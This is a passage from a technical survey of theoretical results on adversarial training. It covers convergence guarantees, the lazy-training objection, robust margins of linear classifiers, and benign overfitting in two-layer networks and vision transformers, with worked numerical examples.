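These results only show that training does nearly as well as the best nearby network, which may not be robust. Gao and colleagues mostly assume that a robust network exists among the functions that an infinitely wide network can represent by moving its weights slightly. They prove this for one type of unit, the square of a ReLU. The proof requires that balls with different labels do not overlap, even after reflection through the origin. The required width is of order (1/ε)^(d+1), times a logarithm. For a loss of ε = 0.1 and CIFAR-10's d = 3,072 input values, this is about 10³⁰⁷³ units.

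The exponent d + 1 comes from turning an average error into a worst-case error. The proof approximates a robust function well on average over the sphere of inputs, but an attacker looks for the worst point. A narrow peak of height ε can occupy a share of the sphere as small as ε^d, so the average error has to be tiny to rule out such peaks. The width also includes a constant that depends on the data and the budget in an unspecified way, so the theorem doesn't show how the width grows with r.

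Zhang and colleagues avoided the exponential dependence on d by constructing a specific robust function. Their inputs all have length 1, so the inner product of two inputs determines their distance: ⟨u, v⟩ = 1 − ‖u − v‖²/2. Let D be the smallest distance between any two training examples, whatever their labels. A perturbed copy of an example xᵢ has an inner product of at least 1 − r²/2 with xᵢ, and of at most 1 − (D − r)²/2 with every other training example. The gap between these two values is

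$$\frac{(D-r)^2-r^2}{2}=\frac{D(D-2r)}{2}.$$

If q is a function that equals 1 above the gap and 0 below it, then the sum f\*(x) = Σ yᵢ q(⟨xᵢ, x⟩) equals the correct label throughout every ball. Like the construction of Yu and colleagues, f\* has one bump per training example, but it adds the bumps instead of taking the largest.

A network near its starting point cannot represent a sharp step cheaply, so Zhang and colleagues replace q with a polynomial that rises within the gap. A narrower gap needs a steeper rise and hence a polynomial of higher degree. With γ = D(D − 2r), a degree of (24/γ)·ln(48n/ε) is enough. The coefficients can grow exponentially with the degree, and the necessary width grows with the coefficients, which is how a power of (n/ε)^(1/γ) enters the theorem:

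> With high probability, the loss under attack is at most ε at some training step if 0 < γ ≤ D(D − 2r), the width is at least a certain polynomial in d and (n/ε)^(1/γ), and training runs for order R²/ε² steps. Here R is a polynomial in (n/ε)^(1/γ).

The condition involves all pairs of examples because f\* adds its bumps together. Between two nearly identical images that both have label 1, the sum would be 2. This is harmless for classification, but the losses in the theorem compare the output with the label as a number. If only a few examples are too close to others, Zhang and colleagues suggest leaving them out of training and counting them as errors.

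### The cost of a larger budget

To see how the requirement grows, take D = 1 and n/ε = 10,000, which suit a training set of 100 examples with labels −1 and 1. If the loss is the absolute difference between output and label, a misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, so an average loss just below 1/100 means no example is misclassified under the attack.

| Budget r | Budget as a share of D/2 | γ | Degree of the polynomial | (n/ε)^(1/γ) |
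|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 314 | 10⁴ |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 349 | 3 × 10⁴ |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 628 | 10⁸ |
| 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 3,140 | 10⁴⁰ |

Close pairs increase the factor as much as large budgets do. With D = 0.5 and a budget of 0.05, γ is 0.2 and the factor is 10²⁰. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues estimate D at about 1.2 for random inputs and take 0.05 as the largest budget in common use.

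The width the theorem requires is an unspecified polynomial in the last column's number, not the number itself. The proof requires the width to be at least of order (R²/ε)²⁴, which would be more than 10²¹⁰ units at r = 0.05 even if R were no larger than the factor in the table. It also requires a width of at least order n⁸, which is about 4 × 10³⁷ for CIFAR-10's 50,000 images.

These figures are upper bounds on the width needed, and there is good reason to doubt that adversarial training at r = 0.45 needs 10⁴⁰ units. Without an attacker, γ is D², and the theorem still requires a width exponential in 1/γ, although ordinary training provably succeeds with a polynomial width. Zhang and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. The exponential growth therefore seems to come at least partly from their method of proof.

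### What the guarantee covers

Both theorems bound the loss against the attack used in training, whatever that attack is. Gao and colleagues explicitly allow an "attack" that leaves every image unchanged, in which case their theorem covers ordinary training and guarantees no robustness. If training uses PGD, the theorems guarantee only that the same PGD procedure cannot break the network.

The bound applies to the best step of training, not necessarily the last. This is a mild limitation, since we can measure the loss under attack at every step and keep the best network. The argument also bounds the average loss over all steps, so at least half the steps have a loss at most twice that average.

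A more restrictive assumption is that the inputs and all their perturbed copies lie on a sphere. Scaling images down and adding a coordinate can put them on a sphere, but this changes the distances and the set of perturbations the attacker may use. The proofs also assume that training changes only the hidden weights and leaves the output weights at their random starting values. Both theorems cover only the training examples. *On achieving optimal adversarial test error* extends the analysis of networks whose weights stay near their starting values to new data, for shallow networks with early stopping and an attacker assumed to be optimal.

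### The lazy-training objection

Both proofs describe lazy training, in which the weights stay so close to their starting values that the network is almost linear in them. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) argues that such networks cannot be robust. Its theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks whose hidden weights start as independent standard normal numbers and whose output weights are ±1/√m. For any given input of length 1, with high probability, moving the input by a single gradient step of size about 1/√d flips the network's prediction. This holds simultaneously for all networks in which every unit's weights are within C/√m of their starting values, for a constant C.

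The reason is that, at random initialization, the output is of order 1 but its gradient with respect to the input has length of order √d, so moving the input about 1/√d against the gradient is enough to change the output's sign. Training within the permitted region changes the output and the gradient by only a constant amount, which is too little to prevent this when d is large. For CIFAR-10, 1/√d is 0.018.

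As a corollary, every network in the region has a robust error of at least 90% on any distribution of inputs on the sphere, at a perturbation budget of about 1/√d. The paper presents this as a result about test error, but it applies to training error too, because the distribution can be uniform over a training set chosen before the weights are randomly initialized. The bound covers all weights in the region, including any selected by training on those examples. If the convergence theorems dealt with the same networks, they would contradict this result.

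Wang and colleagues suggest that Gao and colleagues may be wrong to assume that a robust network exists nearby. They set aside some differences between the two setups as potentially unimportant, including the tied output weights, but the proofs show that the tied weights matter. Gao and colleagues start with pairs of units that have identical hidden weights and opposite output weights, so the starting network outputs exactly zero for every input. Its gradient with respect to the input is therefore also zero, not large and random as the objection requires.

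For example, suppose we shift each unit's weights by v/√m for some vector v, with the sign of the unit's output weight. The output changes by about ⟨v, x⟩/2, which is a linear classifier. With the paired start, nothing else contributes to the output, so the network is robust on any data far enough from the classifier's boundary. With the unpaired start, the output still includes the random function. Its gradient is of order √d, while the learned part's is at most C/2, and the attacker can exploit the random function.

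The objection does not apply to the theorem of Zhang and colleagues either, but for a different reason. Their initialization is unpaired, but their output weights are much smaller, so in the units of Wang and colleagues, a network with a million hidden units starts with an output 100 times smaller. To reach an output of 1 or −1, at least one unit has to move by about 0.1, whereas the region in the objection has a radius of 0.001·C. The network is still almost linear in its weights, but when the width is large, any network that fits the labels lies outside that region.

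The objection also applies only to widths between about d^2.4 and exp(d^0.24). If the constants in both limits are 1, the lower limit exceeds the upper one until the input has about three million values, so the theorem covers no width for images of ordinary size. Gao and colleagues' explicit width is exponential in d, so for large d it exceeds the upper limit whatever the constants are.

Experiments support the basic mechanism at much smaller sizes. Wang and colleagues adversarially trained two-layer networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and after each step they brought every unit's weights back to within a distance V of their starting values. With 1,000 units and V = 0.316, robust test accuracy fell sharply to zero at a budget of about 5/√d. With 784 pixels and a budget of 0.2, robust test accuracy was zero when V was well below 25/√m, but networks with V slightly above this resisted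 the PGD attack completely. At a width of 1,000, that threshold is 0.79, while a unit's starting weight vector has a length of about 28, so moving each unit's weights by about 3% of that length was enough for robustness on this easy task.

The objection does show that the result depends on the choice of starting weights. With the usual independent random weights at the 1/√m scale, a robust fit requires the weights to move further than C/√m from their starting values, so a convergence proof that keeps them within that distance cannot succeed in high dimensions.

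### Convergence without staying near the start

*Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora, 2023) proves a theorem that doesn't require the weights to stay near their starting values. It covers two-layer networks of any width, from any starting weights of bounded size. The units are leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small factor α instead of setting them to zero. The theorem does require that a flat boundary through the origin separate the classes, with every example at least μ away from it, where μ exceeds the perturbation budget r. Mianjy and Arora concede that such data doesn't require a neural network, but they knew of no earlier guarantee even for this case.

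The proof adapts the classic analysis of the perceptron, an early learning rule for linear classifiers:

1. A perturbed example is still at least μ − r from the boundary on the correct side. Every update therefore turns the weights towards the separating direction, by an amount proportional to μ − r and to the slope of the loss.
2. The squared length of the weights grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, so their length grows at most like its square root.
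3. The component of the weights along the separating direction cannot exceed a fixed multiple of their length. If the slope of the loss stayed large, that component would grow in proportion to the number of steps and break this limit.
4. The slope must therefore become small at some point, which means that the network classifies almost all perturbed examples correctly.

The number of training steps grows like 1/(μ − r)². A budget of half the limit μ takes about four times as many steps as a budget near zero, and a budget of nine tenths of μ takes about a hundred times as many. Zhang and colleagues' factor rises from 10⁴ to 10⁴⁰ when their budget reaches nine tenths of its own limit. So a large budget doesn't have to require exponentially more computation, at least when the data are this simple.

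Mianjy and Arora also prove that the attack works, though they had to change it slightly to do so. Let z be the network's output times the true label, which is positive when the network is right. The usual cross-entropy loss, log(1 + e^(−z)), is almost flat when z is large, so PGD takes tiny steps exactly when the network is confidently right and the attack has to lower z the most. They have PGD maximize −log(1 + e^z) instead, which is steep when z is large. The worst perturbation is the same for both losses, since both rise as z falls. In their experiments, the change did not significantly affect how the trained networks performed on test data.

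They state the theorem for training that uses a fresh example at every step, so it bounds the expected error on new data under attack. If training instead draws its examples at random from a fixed training set, the theorem bounds the expected error on that set under attack.

However, the bound weakens as the budget grows. An attack counts as successful only if it makes the output wrong by more than a threshold β, after the hidden weights are scaled to total length 1. This threshold must be at least 2r(1 − α) times the length of the vector of output weights. For inputs of length 1 with r = 0.25 and α = 0.1, that is at least 36% of the largest output the scaled network could produce, so the bound leaves out many wrong predictions. Mianjy and Arora note that shrinking the output weights can make β as small as one likes, but this shrinks the output by the same factor, so the threshold is still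 at least 36% of the largest possible output. The bound covers every error only when α = 1, which makes the network linear.

### Margins after a robust fit

Training can continue after the network classifies every training example correctly under attack, because the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the outputs grow. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied this late phase for ordinary training of homogeneous networks. In a homogeneous network, such as a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. Once the training loss falls below a threshold, gradient descent tends to increase the normalised margin, which is the smallest value of z over the training set divided by the same power of the weights' length. The theorem assumes, rather than proves, that the loss falls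 below the threshold.

Lyu and Zhu (2022) extended this analysis to adversarial training in *Implicit bias of adversarial training for deep neural networks*. For deep linear networks on linearly separable data, they proved that the product of the weight matrices converges in direction to the classifier with the largest margin on the original, unperturbed data. This is expected with an ℓ2 budget, because the attacker reduces every example's distance to a flat boundary by the same amount r, so the same boundary has the largest margin with and without an attack. For non-linear homogeneous networks, their result concerns the margin on the adversarial examples.

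Unlike the classifier margin, this margin is measured in the network's output. The length of the weights limits the network's Lipschitz constant, so a larger normalised margin raises the guaranteed minimum distance to the decision boundary. In a deep network, the true distance can be much larger than this minimum, so it may not grow when the normalised margin does.

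## Linear classifiers, where training and test error can both be computed

The proofs so far concern the training set. To see what a robust fit implies for new data, we can start with linear classifiers, which are simple enough for exact formulas. A linear classifier has a vector w with one weight for each value in the input x, and it predicts the label 1 or −1 from the sign of ⟨w, x⟩. On some data, its robust training error can be zero while its robust test error is close to 100%.

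### The worst perturbation in closed form

Adding δ to an input changes the classifier's output by ⟨w, δ⟩. Within a budget r, an attacker can lower y⟨w, x⟩ by at most r‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of the weights. The dual norm depends on how the budget measures the perturbation:

- With an ℓ2 budget, it is the ordinary length of w, and the best attack moves the input straight towards the boundary.
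- With an ℓ∞ budget, it is the sum of the absolute weights, because the attacker can move every input value by r against the sign of its weight.
- With an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, it is the largest absolute weight, because the attacker does best to spend the whole budget on that one input value.

The usual losses fall as y⟨w, x⟩ rises, so the robust training loss is

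$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle-r\|w\|_*\big).$$

This formula lets us compute the robust error of a linear classifier exactly, because it has no inner maximum to approximate. The robust loss is convex in w for the usual losses, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

A correctly labelled example withstands every attack if its classifier margin, y⟨w, x⟩/‖w‖\*, exceeds r. Let κ be the maximum margin, the largest value that any w can achieve for the smallest margin in the training set. **Zero robust training error is possible exactly when κ > r.** For classifiers of any shape, the limit was half the separation, s/2. The maximum margin can be much smaller than s/2 but never exceeds it, because two examples on opposite sides of a flat boundary, each at least κ away from it, are at least 2κ apart.

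### How fast training finds the robust fit

Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019) studied how long adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget takes when κ > r in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*. If each step is a gradient step on the perturbed examples, the robust logistic loss after t steps is of order 1/t, up to logarithmic factors. Every margin reaches r after a number of steps polynomial in 1/(κ − r). Ordinary gradient descent also tends towards the maximum-margin classifier, but it can take a number of steps exponential in 1/(κ − r) to guarantee the same margin.

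The gradient steps are essential to this result. Charles and colleagues also analysed a procedure that collects all the perturbed examples so far and then picks any linear classifier that labels them all correctly. Even with only two training examples, this procedure can keep choosing classifiers with a margin of at most ε for

$$\tfrac12\exp\!\Big(\frac{c\,(d-1)\,\varepsilon^2}{(\kappa+\varepsilon)^2}\Big)$$

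rounds, where c is a constant and ε is at most r. A space with many dimensions contains exponentially many directions at wide angles to one another, and the procedure can try them one at a time. Each choice fits every perturbed example collected so far, but the next attack still breaks it.

Gradient descent keeps changing the direction of the weight vector w after it reaches a robust fit. In *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022) show that this direction approaches that of the shortest w with y⟨w, x⟩ − r‖w‖\* ≥ 1 on every training example. With an ℓ2 budget, this is again the maximum-margin classifier for the unperturbed data, but with an ℓ∞ budget, the direction changes with r.

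*Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) derives the whole learning curve for adversarial training on Gaussian data. Each step uses a fresh example, so there is no fixed training set and the analysis cannot show a gap between training and test error.

### A worked example

The following example is original to this report. The labels are 1 and −1 with equal probability, and each input is x = yμ + z, where μ is a fixed vector of length 5 and the entries of z are independent standard normal numbers. There are n = 100 training examples, each with d = 10,000 input values, and the perturbation budget is measured in ℓ2 norm. The classifier's weight vector is w = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ, the average of the training inputs multiplied by their labels. The factor 1/n simplifies the arithmetic and doesn't change the predictions.

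1. The weights w are μ plus an average of 100 noise vectors. Each entry of that average has variance 1/100, so its squared length is about d/n = 100. The squared length of μ is 25, and the two parts are nearly perpendicular, so ‖w‖ is about √125 ≈ 11.2. Noise makes up 80% of the squared length.
2. The noise in a new example is independent of w. Its margin is therefore ⟨μ, w⟩/‖w‖ ≈ 25/11.2 ≈ 2.24, plus a standard normal number.
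3. The noise in a training example is also part of w, which adds about ‖zᵢ‖²/n ≈ 100 to its inner product with w. Its margin is therefore about 125/11.2 ≈ 11.2, plus a random number with a standard deviation close to 1. The smallest of 100 such margins is typically about 8.7.

Training examples thus have margins about 8.9 larger than new examples, purely because the classifier has fit their noise. An attack subtracts r from every margin, so robust test accuracy is Φ(2.24 − r), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

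| Budget r | Robust training error | Robust test error | Lowest robust test error of any classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.3% | 0.00003% |
| 1 | 0 | 11% | 0.003% |
| 2 | 0 | 41% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 0 | 99.7% | 50% |
| 8 | 0 | over 99.99% | 50% |

Margins vary across random training sets, but at r = 8 the robust training error is zero for about 93% of those sets. A classifier that always predicts 1 has a robust test error of 50%, which is much lower than the robust fit's error at r = 5.

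The separation of the training set does not predict this. The closest two examples with different labels are about 138 apart, so s/2 is about 69 and the robustness ratio at r = 8 is 0.12. Relative to the separation, this budget is smaller than the usual one on CIFAR-10, where the ratio is 0.30.

### Two causes of the gap

Below r = 5, the high test error comes from having too few examples. The classifier w = μ has a robust accuracy of Φ(5 − r), which is 99.87% at r = 2. No classifier can do better, because an attacker can move each input by r towards the other class. This leaves two Gaussian clouds with centres 5 − r from the origin, on which the best possible accuracy is Φ(5 − r).

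More data brings w closer to μ. For the same 10,000 input values and a budget of 2, the formulas give:

| Training examples n | Typical training margin | Smallest training margin | Robust training error | Robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.2 | 8.7 | 0 | 41% |
| 400 | 7.1 | 4.1 | 0 | 6.2% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.7 | 0 | 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 0.10% | 0.18% |

The very large training margins reflected memorised noise, and they shrink as the classifier improves because each example's own noise makes up a smaller part of w. At 10,000 examples, the classifier no longer fits the training set perfectly under attack, but its robust test error is more than 200 times lower than at 100 examples.

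When r is at least 5, every classifier has an expected error of at least one half on attacked inputs, however much data it is trained on. This is because the attacker can subtract yμ from every input, leaving only the noise z, which has the same distribution for both labels. A classifier can still fit the training set robustly because a finite sample of high-dimensional noise vectors is spread out enough to memorise.

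### The robust separability threshold

The sum of the examples is a crude classifier, so one might suspect that proper adversarial training would do better. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi computed exact limits for the same kind of data as n and d grow in a fixed ratio. They found a sharp threshold. If n/d is below it, a robust linear fit exists with probability approaching 1, and if n/d is above it, the probability approaches 0. For ℓ2 budgets, their formula is equivalent to the following condition: a robust fit exists if some number c between −1 and 1 satisfies

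$$\frac nd\;\mathbb E\big[(r-c\|\mu\|+g)_+^2\big]\;<\;1-c^2,$$

where g is a standard normal number and (·)₊ replaces negative values by zero.

Here c is the cosine of the angle between the classifier and μ. Roughly, the part of the classifier along μ gives an example a margin of c‖μ‖ − g, and the expectation measures how far such margins fall short of r. The rest of the weight vector, which has 1 − c² of the squared length, must make up the shortfall by fitting noise, and this gets harder as the number of examples per dimension rises.

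For d = 10,000 and ‖μ‖ = 5, the condition gives these limits on the size of a training set that a linear classifier can fit robustly:

| Budget r | Largest training set with a robust linear fit |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 1.9 million |
| 5 | about 1,900 |
| 8 | about 250 |
| 11 | about 100 |

At r = 8, a robust fit to 250 examples exists even though no classifier can do better than chance on new examples under attack. With a few hundred more examples, a robust fit would almost certainly no longer exist.

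For the original 100 examples, the formula gives about 11.1 as the largest budget with a robust fit. Adversarial training at any ℓ2 budget below that converges to the maximum-margin classifier, which has a robust test accuracy of Φ(2.22 − r). This is slightly lower than the accuracy of the classifier that sums the examples, so using that crude classifier did not cause the gap.

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi's predictions closely matched their simulations, which used d = 400, ‖μ‖ near 1 and 100 trials per point. When a robust fit existed, accuracy on unaltered inputs did not depend on the ℓ2 budget, while robust accuracy fell as the budget grew. Once the budget was too large for a robust fit, raising it further improved accuracy on unaltered inputs, until the budget was so large that training shrank the weights to zero.

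For ℓ∞ budgets, by contrast, accuracy on unaltered inputs fell as the budget grew for as long as a robust fit was possible, then rose for a while, and finally fell again. For some ratios of n to d, robust accuracy also began to rise after its initial decline, even though the test attack was getting stronger too. At least on these data, test performance can improve after the budget becomes too large for zero robust training error.

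### Stopping short of the robust fit

In the worked example, the two classes overlap slightly, so even the best classifier makes a few errors on unaltered inputs. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) removed this overlap in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*. Their inputs are standard Gaussian vectors, and the label is the sign of the first input value. They trained a linear classifier adversarially on 1,000 examples with 8,000 input values each, using an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. They added a ridge penalty, λ times the squared length of the weights, to the robust loss and varied λ.

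Robust training error reaches zero when the penalty λ is small enough. Reducing λ well below that point substantially increased both ordinary and robust test error. Stopping gradient descent early had the same benefit as a larger λ.

The attack can create label noise. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.1 can change the sign of the first input value in about 8% of examples, so the classifier is then trained on the wrong label for some inputs. Donhauser and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with consistent perturbations, which do not change the first input value and so never change the true label. The robust test error was about the same, and the penalised classifier again did better than the robust fit. They also derived the exact limiting test error for both kinds of perturbation, with the budget shrinking like 1/√d, and the penalised classifier has the same advantage there.

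With consistent perturbations, the true rule fits the training set robustly and has zero robust test error. Its average margin is about 0.8, but its smallest margin on 1,000 examples is only about 0.001, because some inputs lie almost on the boundary. Gradient descent run to convergence maximises the smallest margin, so it moves away from the true rule to a different robust fit with larger margins on those few inputs.

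The training inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, so raising the smallest margin means spreading weight over many irrelevant input values. This makes the classifier more vulnerable to an ℓ∞ attack, whose effect grows with the sum of the absolute weights. According to Donhauser and colleagues, a strong penalty instead favours a large average margin, which concentrates the weight on a few input values. They offer this as a conjecture, supported by simulations.

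Another experiment fits this explanation. Flipping enough training labels to make a robust fit impossible lowered the unpenalised classifier's robust test error. The paper doesn't recommend this as a method, because the best ridge penalty on the same data always did better.

They found a similar effect in linear regression under consistent ℓ2 perturbations. Let P be the squared error of the weights along the true direction and O the squared length of the weights in all other directions. Without noise, the ordinary expected squared error is P + O, and the robust one is

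$$P+(1+r^2)\,O+\sqrt{\tfrac{8r^2}{\pi}\,O\,(P+O)} .$$

The attack makes errors in irrelevant directions more harmful. A ridge penalty reduces O faster than it increases P, so some penalty is better than none at r = 0.4, although a penalty doesn't help without an attack. This result is for an ordinary fit that matches every training target exactly, because a regression model cannot reach zero robust loss on noiseless data of this kind with the full ℓ2 ball.

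These results apply to the particular fits that gradient descent selects. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) examines more broadly whether any method that fits its training data exactly or almost exactly can be provably robust in regression. In linear classification with consistent perturbations, a classifier with zero robust training error can also have zero robust test error, because the true rule has both.

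### When a larger training budget does harm

In the classification experiments of Donhauser and colleagues, adversarial training still gave much better robust accuracy than ordinary training. In *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) found a setting where adversarial training gives worse robust accuracy. In one of their simulations, each of the 50 training examples has 1,000 input values. The first value is 6 for one class and −6 for the other, and the rest are noise. The attacker may change only the first value, by less than 6, so the sign of that value always gives the right label.

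They proved that whenever n < d − 1, **robust test error rises steadily with the training budget**. If the noise is standard normal, the robust test accuracy of the classifier that adversarial training converges to is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{(6-r_{\text{train}})(6-r_{\text{test}})}{\tilde\gamma}\right),$$

where γ̃ is the largest margin that a classifier can get on the training set from the noise values alone. For 50 examples, it is about √(999/50) ≈ 4.5. If the attacker has a budget of 4.5 at test time, the formula gives these errors:

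| Training budget | Robust training error at that budget | Robust test error at budget 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2% |
| 1.5 | 0 | 7% |
| 3 | 0 | 16% |
| 4.5 | 0 | 31% |

The standard advice, to match the training budget to the attack, gives the highest error in the table. In the formula for the weights, the weight on the first input value is proportional to 6 − r_train, and the length of the vector of other weights is proportional to γ̃. The attack during training shrinks the only useful signal from 6 to 1.5 but leaves the noise just as useful for separating the 50 training examples, so the classifier relies on noise that will be different in new examples.

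The result holds only for attacks aimed along the true signal or for small enough ℓ1 balls. An ℓ1 attack targets the input value with the largest weight, which in this setting is the first. With an ℓ2 ball, every training budget that allows a robust fit leads to the same maximum-margin classifier, so increasing the budget within that range has no effect.

Clarysse and colleagues then looked for the effect in deep networks, using attacks that hide part of the object in a picture. On small subsets of CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet18, a standard image network, against an attacker who can black out any 2 × 2 square of pixels. On Waterbirds, a dataset of water and land birds pasted onto varied backgrounds, they trained a larger network against motion blur or changes in the bird's lighting. On both datasets, adversarial training increased robust test error when there were few training examples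 and reduced it when there were enough. For the lighting attack, it began to help at about 200 training images.

With 20 training images, networks trained against the lighting attack changed their predictions slightly less often under attack, but they made so many more mistakes on unaltered images that robust error rose. On CIFAR-10, searching more thoroughly for the worst square during training raised robust test error further. Early stopping did not remove the harm on Waterbirds.

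These image experiments used very small training sets and attacks that remove information about the object, so they are not evidence that adversarial training at 8/255 on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images is counterproductive.

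## Proofs about the test error of networks that fit robustly

A linear classifier with zero robust training error can have a robust test error that is low or close to 100%. Theorems about neural networks also cover both success and failure on new data. Some show that a network can fit noisy training data robustly and still be nearly as robust as possible on new data. Others show that a network can fit the training set under attack and do well on unaltered inputs, but fail on new inputs under attack.

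### Two-layer networks on noisy data

Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, proved a favourable theorem about both training and test error. Their inputs resemble those of the Gaussian example and have the form x = yμ + ξ, where μ is a fixed signal and the entries of ξ are independent noise with a spread of order 1. A fraction β of the labels, chosen at random, is wrong, so no classifier can have a test error much below β. Overfitting is benign if the network fits every training label, including the wrong ones, but still has a robust test error close to β.

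They train the hidden weights of a two-layer network by gradient descent, with an ℓ2 attacker that always finds the worst perturbation. For ReLU units, the main assumptions are:

- The number of input values d is at least of order n‖μ‖² and n²(log n + r²).
- The share β of wrong labels is below a small constant.
- The starting weights are so small that the first gradient step outweighs them, and the units start in pairs whose outputs cancel.
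- The first step uses unperturbed examples.
- The signal is strong enough, with ‖μ‖² at least of order √(d/n) and log n, up to further logarithms.
- The budget r is at most ‖μ‖.

Under these assumptions, the robust training error reaches zero and the robust training loss becomes as small as one likes, with high probability. The ordinary test error exceeds β by at most 2·exp(−cn‖μ‖⁴/d), for a constant c. Both statements hold for budgets up to the full size of the signal. The bound on robust test error needs a smaller budget:

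$$\text{if}\quad \frac{r}{\|\mu\|}\le\frac1C\sqrt{\frac{n\|\mu\|^2}{d}},\quad\text{it is at most}\quad \beta+2\exp\!\Big(-c\,\|\mu\|^2\Big(\frac1C\sqrt{\frac{n\|\mu\|^2}{d}}-\frac{r}{\|\mu\|}\Big)^2\Big).$$

The constant C is unspecified. The theorem also assumes that d is at least C·n‖μ‖², so the largest budget this bound can cover is ‖μ‖/C^1.5, which would be about 3% of ‖μ‖ if C were 10.

A rough calculation shows why the limits for training and test data differ. The first gradient step makes the weights roughly proportional to the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. This is the crude classifier from the Gaussian example, whose weight vector has length about √(nd).

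1. As in the Gaussian example, a training example's own noise raises its score, here by about d. The signal contributes at most about n‖μ‖², which is less than d, so even a wrongly labelled example gets its assigned label.
2. An attack lowers the score by at most r√(nd). This is less than d if r is below √(d/n), and √(d/n) is larger than ‖μ‖ under the theorem's assumptions. The fit is therefore robust.
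3. A new example gets only the signal's contribution of about n‖μ‖². The attack lowers its score by the same r√(nd), so its label survives only if r/‖μ‖ is below √(n‖μ‖²/d). This is the condition in the theorem, apart from the constant.

The rest of the proof shows that this still holds as training continues. The slopes of the examples' losses always stay within a constant factor of one another, so the few wrong labels cannot outweigh the many right ones, and the weights keep growing along μ. An argument like Mianjy and Arora's perceptron analysis then shows that the robust loss goes to zero. Unlike their theorem, this one doesn't require a flat boundary that separates the whole distribution, and the weights may move arbitrarily far from their starting values.

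Wang, Zhang and Arora also proved that every classifier has a robust test error of at least one half when r ≥ ‖μ‖, because the attacker can remove the signal. Both theorems apply at r = ‖μ‖, so the same trained network has zero robust training error, an ordinary test error close to β and a robust test error of at least 50%. For smaller budgets, their lower bound with Gaussian noise works out to β + (½ − β)·Φ(r − ‖μ‖). With ‖μ‖ = 5 and 10% wrong labels, no classifier can get below about 16% at r = 4. For budgets between the largest one covered by the favourable bound and ‖μ‖, the robust fit is guaranteed, but the theorem gives no upper bound on robust test error.

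The experiment used 100 training examples with 10% wrong labels, a ReLU network with 1,000 hidden units, and a PGD attack. With ‖μ‖ = 5, d = 1,000 and budgets of 5%, 10% and 15% of ‖μ‖, the robust training loss went to zero and the robust test error approached 10%, the share of wrong labels. Since d was well below n² = 10,000 and the network used standard starting weights, benign overfitting can occur outside the theorem's assumptions. But the largest budget was only 0.75, so the experiment did not test budgets close to the signal size.

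### A simplified vision transformer

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar theorem for a network with an attention layer. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches. For each patch, attention computes weights and uses them to average information from all the patches. Training can make the network give most of the weight to the informative patches.

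In their model, an input has M patches. One contains a signal, which is μ₊ for one class and μ₋ for the other. The two signals have equal length ‖μ‖ and are perpendicular. The other patches contain Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and the attacker may move every patch by up to r in ℓ2 norm. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is ‖μ‖/(σ√d), where d is the number of values in a patch. There are three ranges of budgets:

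- **Small budgets**, up to order ‖μ‖/log h, where h is the width of the attention layer. The attack changes the attention weights by at most a constant factor, so training proceeds much as it would without an attacker. The network learns to attend to the signal patch, provided that n·SNR² is at least a constant.
- **Moderate budgets**, from there up to order ‖μ‖. The perturbations cancel the difference between the updates for signal patches and noise patches. Every attention weight stays close to its starting value of 1/M, so the network averages all patches equally and is effectively a linear classifier. It can still reach a robust training loss of ε, but it needs M times as many steps, and n·SNR² must be at least of order 1/ε.
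- **Large budgets**, of ‖μ‖ or more. Every classifier has a robust test error of at least 25%.

If the hidden constant were 1, attention would stop learning at a perturbation budget of about a fifth of the signal size for h = 128, the value used in the paper's synthetic experiments. For both small and moderate budgets, the robust test error is at most exp(−C·d·SNR²·(1 − r/‖μ‖)²).

The hidden constant in "order ‖μ‖" must be below 0.71, so the moderate range ends earlier than the formula suggests. The two signals are perpendicular vectors of length ‖μ‖, which puts them √2·‖μ‖ apart. An attacker with a budget of 0.71‖μ‖ can therefore move either signal to their midpoint, and every classifier has a robust error of at least one half. This also means the 25% bound for r ≥ ‖μ‖ is weaker than it could be.

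The data in this theorem contain no wrong labels, so the network may memorise noise patches but never has to fit a label that contradicts the signal. This is an easier form of benign overfitting than the one in the two-layer theorem. In synthetic experiments with between 2 and 22 training examples and a base budget of 5% of the signal, test accuracy changed from low to high near a constant value of n·SNR², as the theorem predicts.

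### Networks constructed to fit and generalise

The next theorem is about which robust fits exist and does not address which ones training finds. In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) start with a network that approximates the best possible classifier. They then change its output only in small cubes around the training examples, so that it fits every training label robustly against an ℓ∞ attack.

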